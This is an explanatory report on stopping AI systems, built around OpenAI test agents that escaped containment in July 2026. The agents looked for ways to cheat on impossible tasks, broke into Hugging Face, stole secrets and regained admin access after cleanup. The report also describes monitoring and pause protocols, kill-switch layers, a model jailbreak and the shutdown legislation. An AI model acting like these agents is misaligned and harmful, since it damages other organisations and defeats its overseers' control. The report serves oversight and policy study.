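In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but it only began to do so nearly twelve days after the agents got out, because until then its staff did not understand what the agents were doing.

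### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, played a smaller part.

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

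The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on a shared internal service, and reached the internet by 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May |
| 27 June | Searched the test network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
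| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found login details for Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Were active inside OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
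| 19 July | Took control of part of those systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI linked its alert to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. OpenAI found that the agents had also run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

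The attack had shrunk before Hugging Face ended it. Three researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The researchers thought an outside process had probably killed them, but did not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

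### The warnings that did not lead to a stop

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, eventually connected the signs of an intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT firm noze, says that several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts had too low a priority for anyone to see the whole pattern in time. The busiest day of the attack, 11 July, was a Saturday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

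OpenAI had more warning, but the team that noticed the agents' messages and internet access in May did not tell the people who handled the overloaded service in July. They treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. Waymo made a similar mistake that month when it resumed freeway rides too early.

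Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision of 27 June matters most, because the on-call staff had considered stopping the test. They knew that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. Stopping then would have delayed an internal test that no customer relied on.

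On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's computers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. By then Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

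The system still needed work to make it safe after the test stopped, as a reactor does after a scram. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down six programs they had left running. The day before, agents running on a different model had found a key left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI also had to find every copy of the research model, because a company can't stop a model completely unless it knows everywhere the model is running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work using that family of models, and on 25 July it ended all training and inference with the model itself. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

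### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies soon reported similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

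In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a case of its own (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

Some mistakes went unnoticed for much longer than the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), and the police called the delay "unacceptable". A stop control would not have helped during those two months because nobody knew there was a problem.

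### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its procedure so that uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the steps:

1. Automated detectors check the model's activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated reviewers.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system identifies a concern.
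3. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong to let it continue. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, and the alert had paged staff immediately, they would have paused the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

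OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and a new kind of misbehavior may be harder to recognise.

The procedure applies to training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra, a more powerful model it was then preparing to release. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers. Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests from which agents escaped.

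Once staff decide to stop something, OpenAI's Control Room system carries out the decision. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects all inference in the company's research systems and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It is fail-safe because output also stops if Control Room fails, but a single fault could needlessly interrupt a great deal of research.

### Why a refinery can stop faster

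In a refinery, valves close automatically when sensors detect excess pressure. OpenAI's rule instead gives people up to half an hour to investigate after they are paged. By noze's count, the agents carried out 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, an average of about 160 every half-hour, or about three in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs.

To remove some of this delay, OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. This would be a form of dead man's control. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

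This decision is harder to automate than closing a valve. A pressure sensor measures one quantity, and engineers know what pressure the pipe can withstand. A monitoring system has to determine whether a series of actions is permitted. During a hacking test, the AI is supposed to break into the target, but it is an emergency if the AI breaks into another company's computer.

False alarms therefore matter, and they disrupt more work when each one stops more agents. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents a day and its monitoring wrongly reports a severe problem in one run out of 5,000, or ten times a day. If each false alarm pauses one agent for half an hour, the company loses five agent-hours a day. If each pauses a test with 5,000 agents for the same time, the company loses 25,000. Staff would soon want to bypass an automatic stop that halted whole tests this often.

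OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. Successive reviewers can reduce false alarms, much as voting does among sensors. But as with voting, requiring more reviewers to confirm a concern before anything stops also creates more chances to dismiss a real one.

AI companies have an easier task than refineries in one respect, because pausing an internal test rarely endangers anyone and staff can usually resume it after a false alarm. An automatic stop therefore makes more sense for research than for a model that a hospital or power company is using.

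### Pauses, restrictions and Microsoft's draft code

The companies also adopted measures that stop only part of their work. After the break-in, OpenAI paused inference in its research systems wherever a leading model could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume, giving priority to safety research. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

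Anthropic did not think it needed to follow. It argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had already begun to disclose break-ins by its own models. On 9 October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

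This restriction removed the connection to the outside world that all these incidents had in common. Anthropic could keep testing its models and restore access later, but without that access it learns less about how they behave on the live internet, where customers will use them.

Some controls stop only one agent, without interrupting other users. In July OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a user's session and alert the user if a model seems to be bypassing a restriction. For developers who build products on its models, OpenAI offers monitoring that can stop a flagged conversation.

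These controls all act on a model from outside, but Microsoft has also proposed that its models should cooperate with human control. In September 2026 it published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

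The second requirement addresses the behavior behind the OpenAI incident, in which agents given impossible tasks rarely gave up. OpenAI has also begun to reward models during training for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. But a code describes how a model should behave, and training may not produce that behavior. Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 how hard it is to specify a goal that makes a system indifferent to its own shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

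In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026).

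### Where a running system can be cut off

An AI agent depends on computers, software and network connections that often belong to different organisations. Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed kill switches at several levels, from the hardware to the software through which an agent acts. They wrote for policymakers considering shutdown requirements, such as those in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. They point out that the organisation able to use a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

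The table sets out six places where someone could intervene, and the usual consequences.

| Place | Who holds the control | What else stops | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The company that sells access to the model | Everything the customer runs through the account | Yes, within minutes |
| Agent credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Whoever issued them, often the owner of the system that the agent is using | Other programs that use the same credentials | Yes, by issuing new ones |
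| Model service | The company that runs the model, either its developer or a cloud provider | Anything from one conversation to every use of the model | Yes, as long as the company keeps the weights |
| Chip | The operator of the computers | Other work on the chip, and often a whole copy of the model, because large models run on several chips at once | Yes, but with the loss of unsaved work |
| Data centre | Its operator or electricity supplier | The work of every customer in the building | Slowly, and a sudden power cut can damage data or equipment |
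| Network | The data centre, an internet provider or the owner of the system under attack | Anything from one address to a whole region's connections | Usually, and quickly |

Stops vary in size within each level as well as between levels. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A broader stop does more collateral damage, so they advise looking for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. The chip licences that researchers proposed in 2024 would also give regulators a control at the chip level.

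Revoking credentials or blocking an address keeps an agent away from a particular system, but the agent keeps running and may find another route. Suspending the account or stopping the model prevents the agent from deciding on further actions, but any program it has already started elsewhere can keep running. Responders will often need one control of each kind.

A network cut can also disconnect the people trying to fix the problem. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to repair it, and some engineers had to go to the data centres in person.

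### An agent with stolen credentials

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to arrange deliveries. An AI company hosts the model, and the agent's other software runs on a server that the shop rents from a cloud provider. The agent comes across a password for a delivery firm's database and begins to copy 200 customer records a minute. The delivery firm notices after ten minutes.

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where an incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective action is, who controls that action and how to check that it worked. The delivery firm cannot answer the first question yet because its records show only an internet address belonging to the cloud provider.

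The firm can still change the password, because it owns the database. If this takes five minutes, the agent will have copied 3,000 records. Two of the firm's own programs use the same password and will stop working until staff update them. The firm can check its logs to confirm that the copying has ended.

The agent may hold other passwords, so somebody also has to stop the agent. The delivery firm contacts the cloud provider, which identifies the shop, and the shop pauses the agent. If this took two hours and the firm had not already changed the password, the agent would have copied 26,000 records.

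If nobody at the shop answers, the cloud provider can disconnect the server, or the AI company can suspend the shop's account. Suspending the account also stops the shop's other agents, including one that handles refunds. Cutting power to the data centre would stop the agent too, but would interrupt service for thousands of unrelated customers.

None of these actions recovers the copied records. Before restarting the agent, the shop has to find out where the records went, replace every password the agent could have seen, and remove anything it left running.

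Hugging Face faced a similar situation in July. It replaced its credentials and rebuilt the affected computers without knowing whose agents it was locking out. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible.

If the agent uses an open-weight model, the model's developer has no account to suspend, but the cloud provider can still turn off the rented server. If the agent also runs on someone's own computers in an unknown place, the delivery firm can only change its password and block the connection.

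### Worldwide measures against a rogue system

Stopping an AI system becomes far harder once copies of it are running in many unknown places. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered this situation in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He examined three possible responses to a system that had escaped human control and spread around the world:

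- **An electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could disable electronic equipment over a wide area. They would also damage the power grids and communications that people depend on, and some of the computers running the AI system might survive.
- **A global internet shutdown.** No single organisation controls the internet, and its design helps traffic find a way around broken connections. A shutdown would require cooperation between a great many operators and governments. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks and the response to the emergency, while existing copies of the AI system could keep running.
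- **Specialised AI programs.** These could hunt for the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. They would need to be effective against a very capable opponent, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer found that none of the three was a dependable solution. The first two could themselves cause a catastrophe, so a government would need to be very sure of the danger before using them. By then, the system might have spread further.

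No AI system has ever spread in this way, so the assessment is based on what is known about the technologies rather than on experience. Such a spread would be very different from what happened in July 2026, when the agents used computers belonging to several other organisations but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's own equipment. OpenAI could stop the agents without finding every computer they had entered or getting permission from another company or a government.

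That advantage lasts only while nobody else has the weights. After the incident, OpenAI moved the model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys that protected them.

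## Government power to order an AI shutdown, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped its own models on its own equipment. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. No law specifically gave officials the power to switch off an AI system, so the Department of Commerce used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners.

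### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work and offered Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker.

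At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The ban also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* attributes this to the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreign national access on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

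The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the withdrawal did very little to limit what attackers could do and resembles a spurious trip in a refinery. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers to check.

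More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which included over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive.

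### What the withdrawal cost

The consultancy Gartner noted that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which limited the immediate damage. Few organisations could have come to depend on it, and its users still had Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. Security teams had more to lose, because they were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did. American partners on the government's list waited two weeks for access. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, some of them abroad.

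Restoring the models was technically easy because Anthropic still had the weights and the servers. Fable 5 returned with a newly trained classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government more access to powerful models before their release.

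Some of the commercial effects lasted longer. Forrester, another consultancy, advised businesses in *Total Recall* to explore running models on their own computers and to consider backup suppliers in other regions. In October Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

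The eventual remedy was a better filter on one kind of request, which the government could have asked for first while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running. Export controls were a poor tool because they depend on who receives a product, and the concern was about one thing the product could do. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, officials had also asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to voluntarily take Fable 5 off the market entirely, and he had resisted.

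### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

Ten days before the directive, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for sharing powerful models with the government before release. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the order creates no mandatory licensing and could not lawfully have done so without authority from Congress. When the government used export controls on Anthropic, it relied on a power it already had.

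OpenAI soon came under pressure as well. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that were still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and who may see it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration was still keeping the framework secret.

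AI companies outside the framework have nothing like an oil platform's cause-and-effect charts, so they can't tell which finding would lead the government to restrict a model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill to give the government explicit shutdown power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the break-in and the June withdrawal, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

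The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring the companies it covers to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output;
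- end users' access to the model;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident or breaks the law or the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it.

#### The optional graduated framework

Only the third of those abilities is a partial control. The bill lists further measures to match the severity and urgency of a risk. A company could slow the model, limit users' access, reduce the model's computing power, disable one capability, suspend the whole system or shut it down. It could also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The list closely resembles the one that O'Brien and colleagues drew up in 2023.

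But the Secretary only has to "consider" requiring these measures, along with the risk that they would disrupt critical infrastructure. A Secretary who considered them and required only the four basic abilities would comply with the law. Lieu's office goes further than the text when it says the bill would require companies to be able to throttle their systems and would establish a graduated framework.

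The bill doesn't require companies to test their controls, either, though the Secretary's rules might. European trading firms, by contrast, must test their kill functions every year. Another clause may weaken the duty further by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency could argue that it had a month to repair the control.

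The Secretary would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The binding rules would be due after 90 days, so companies might have to build the controls before seeing the government's advice on how they should work.

#### How an emergency order would work

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
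2. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can include any of the four basic abilities.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, and tells affected users as far as practicable.
4. The Secretary verifies compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises, and reports to Congress.
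5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
6. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

Preserving the weights makes even a full shutdown reversible, and investigators can use them with the operating records to find out what went wrong. But preserving them also keeps a dangerous model in existence, so the company has to protect it from theft.

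Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an order up to $20 million a day. To be covered, a company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the lower penalty could exceed everything the smallest covered company earns from its models. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, even the higher penalty would take less than 15% of revenue, and the company might choose to pay rather than obey. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

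### Which incidents the bill would cover

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
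- the system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Without this exclusion, a company could receive a shutdown order for every fault it found, which would give it a reason to stop looking.

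The bill's exemption for testing also makes it doubtful that the bill would have covered the escape of July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out while taking ExploitGym, a structured test, and the company could have argued that everything they did was part of that test. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they entered Hugging Face's servers. The government's reading is more sensible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company's argument might still have succeeded. Lieu's office also refers to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", and the research model behind most of the July activity had not been deployed.

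The bill's second limit is that it covers only companies that meet the revenue test and offer the technology to others, through a hosted service or something similar. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. OpenAI would qualify because of ChatGPT, and the required abilities could then extend to its unreleased models if they cost enough to develop. A company that kept a powerful model entirely for its own use would not be covered.

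The revenue test is ambiguous too. If "such technology" means a company's large models in general, Anthropic was easily covered in June. If it means one particular model, Fable 5 had earned nothing in the previous year and would have been exempt until at least 2027. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, which could settle this. It has no such requirement for the definition of an incident, so changing the exclusion for testing would probably take a new law.

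Even on the broadest reading, the bill would have done little to shorten the July break-in. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and the Secretary would not have known which company to order until OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models.

The June withdrawal is also a poor match for the bill's conditions. Researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but the model had not killed anyone, resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors. The government might have argued that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but the jailbreak happened during research, which the bill's exclusion probably covers. The bill also leaves export controls unchanged, so officials could still use them in a similar case without meeting the bill's conditions.

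### Proof before or after a shutdown

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

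The AI Kill Switch Act lets the government act first and the company appeal afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to prove its case before acting. Both approaches have drawbacks, which can be compared with a simple calculation.

Suppose a court needs two days to decide, and a mistaken order under the Act lasts for seven, the longest that the company and the Secretary could take over a request to reconsider. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm a dangerous model does each day, and W the daily cost of shutting down a safe one. Waiting for the court costs 2pH on average, and acting first costs 7(1 − p)W. Acting first is better if:

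H/W > 3.5 × (1 − p)/p

| Chance that the danger is real | How large the daily harm must be to justify acting first |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 31.5 times the daily cost of a mistaken shutdown |
| 50% | More than 3.5 times |
| 90% | More than 0.4 times |

The calculation assumes the two days and treats the harm as steady, but an agent that is breaking into other systems may do most of its damage in the first hours, which favors acting first in an emergency. The June case favors requiring proof first, because the reported technique had caused no known harm and the withdrawal affected a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government could have waited for a hearing. A law could combine the two approaches by allowing an immediate order that expires after a few days unless a court confirms it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date, so a mistaken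 order stays in force until the Secretary or a court ends it.

### California's order and recommendations

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability. Almost two years later, he asked for advice on a similar requirement. His *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, refers to AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols and hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

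The order did not create a kill switch. It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise the governor on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the largest developers' laboratories for periodic audits;
- having such organisations check the safety documents that companies already have to file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying continually that it works;
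- widening the list of incidents that companies must report, so that it includes the kinds of loss of control seen in 2026.

Continual verification addresses a gap in the federal bill, under which a company may not discover that its switch is broken until it has to use it. California would first need suitable verifiers. Newsom had signed SB 813, a law to certify them, that month, and the order gave the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules.

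The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set basic safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training as well as after release. It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

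Testing during training would cover models that no customer has used, such as the one behind the July escape. But the recommendations have no force until the legislature enacts them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so turning them into law will fall largely to his successor. A federal law similar to Anthropic's draft might also override whatever California passes.

| Measure | Who decides on a shutdown | What the decision requires | Position in early December 2026 |
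|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June | Commerce Department | A judgement about national security | Lifted for both models, but still available to the government |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident outside testing | Not passed; it lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |
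| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Awaiting legislation |

### Objections to a government switch

#### Political misuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes, and the June directive gave critics an example. Kahn (2026) describes the background in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the directive was probably another attempt to hurt a company out of favor.

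Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, said on X that he could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or taking national security to extremes. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had invited the directive by advertising how dangerous its model was. The pressure on OpenAI later that month suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI only had to limit a new release, and officials may still have had a political motive for treating Anthropic more harshly.

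Supporters of legislation can answer that the government has already shown it can force a withdrawal, and that a statute would at least set conditions. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a finding that an incident has occurred, a report to Congress and a right to go to court. But these conditions are looser than they look, because the bill sets no minimum level of harm for concealment or loss of control. A coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitor might give the Secretary grounds to act. The company's main protection would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate, which the Secretary is the first to judge. The public might also struggle to check the decision, because the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws.

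#### Harm to services that depend on the model

Fable 5's users lost a three-day-old model and could return to its predecessor. If the government had withdrawn a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year, the shutdown could have done more harm than the fault that led to it. The bill partly addresses this risk by requiring the company to notify users, but it lists backup systems only as an optional measure.

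Customers can arrange their own protection against a shutdown. Forrester argued that the problem in June was reliance on a single supplier, not government oversight. But if customers follow its advice by running models on their own computers, nobody else can switch those models off, even when there is a good reason to. A government that uses its shutdown power carelessly could therefore end up able to stop fewer systems.

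#### Open-weight and foreign models

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness, because it would reach only the copies that large companies host for customers. The Secretary must consider how companies release their weights when updating the bill's definitions. Courts may block any attempt to go further, because the Supreme Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

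Shutdown orders are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. Stratfor warned that American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. In June, the government's directive had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which could produce the same exploit as Fable 5.

These limits are a reason to check whether other models can already do the same thing before ordering a withdrawal. They are a weaker argument against having a switch at all, because if the most capable model is the first to develop a dangerous ability, stopping it gives defenders time to prepare, even if other developers catch up later.

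#### Reluctance to use the switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the controls without specifying when to use them. Unless the Secretary issued an order, a company could leave a model running during a serious incident, as long as it reported the incident within 15 days. Companies have commercial reasons to do this when the model is popular. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to write down the conditions for a full shutdown.

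Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, predicted that developers able to monitor and stop their agents would win customers in higher-stakes markets. In a statement that Lieu's office published, he compared good controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. Winning those customers is a reason to build a shutdown switch and advertise it, but a developer will then find it harder to use the switch, because more customers will depend on the model.

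Officials may also hesitate to order a shutdown. The Secretary "may" issue an order after an incident but doesn't have to, and would share the blame if hospitals or banks lost a service they needed. The penalty for disobeying an order applies only after the Secretary issues one.

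## One emergency stop or a series of smaller steps: the arguments tested

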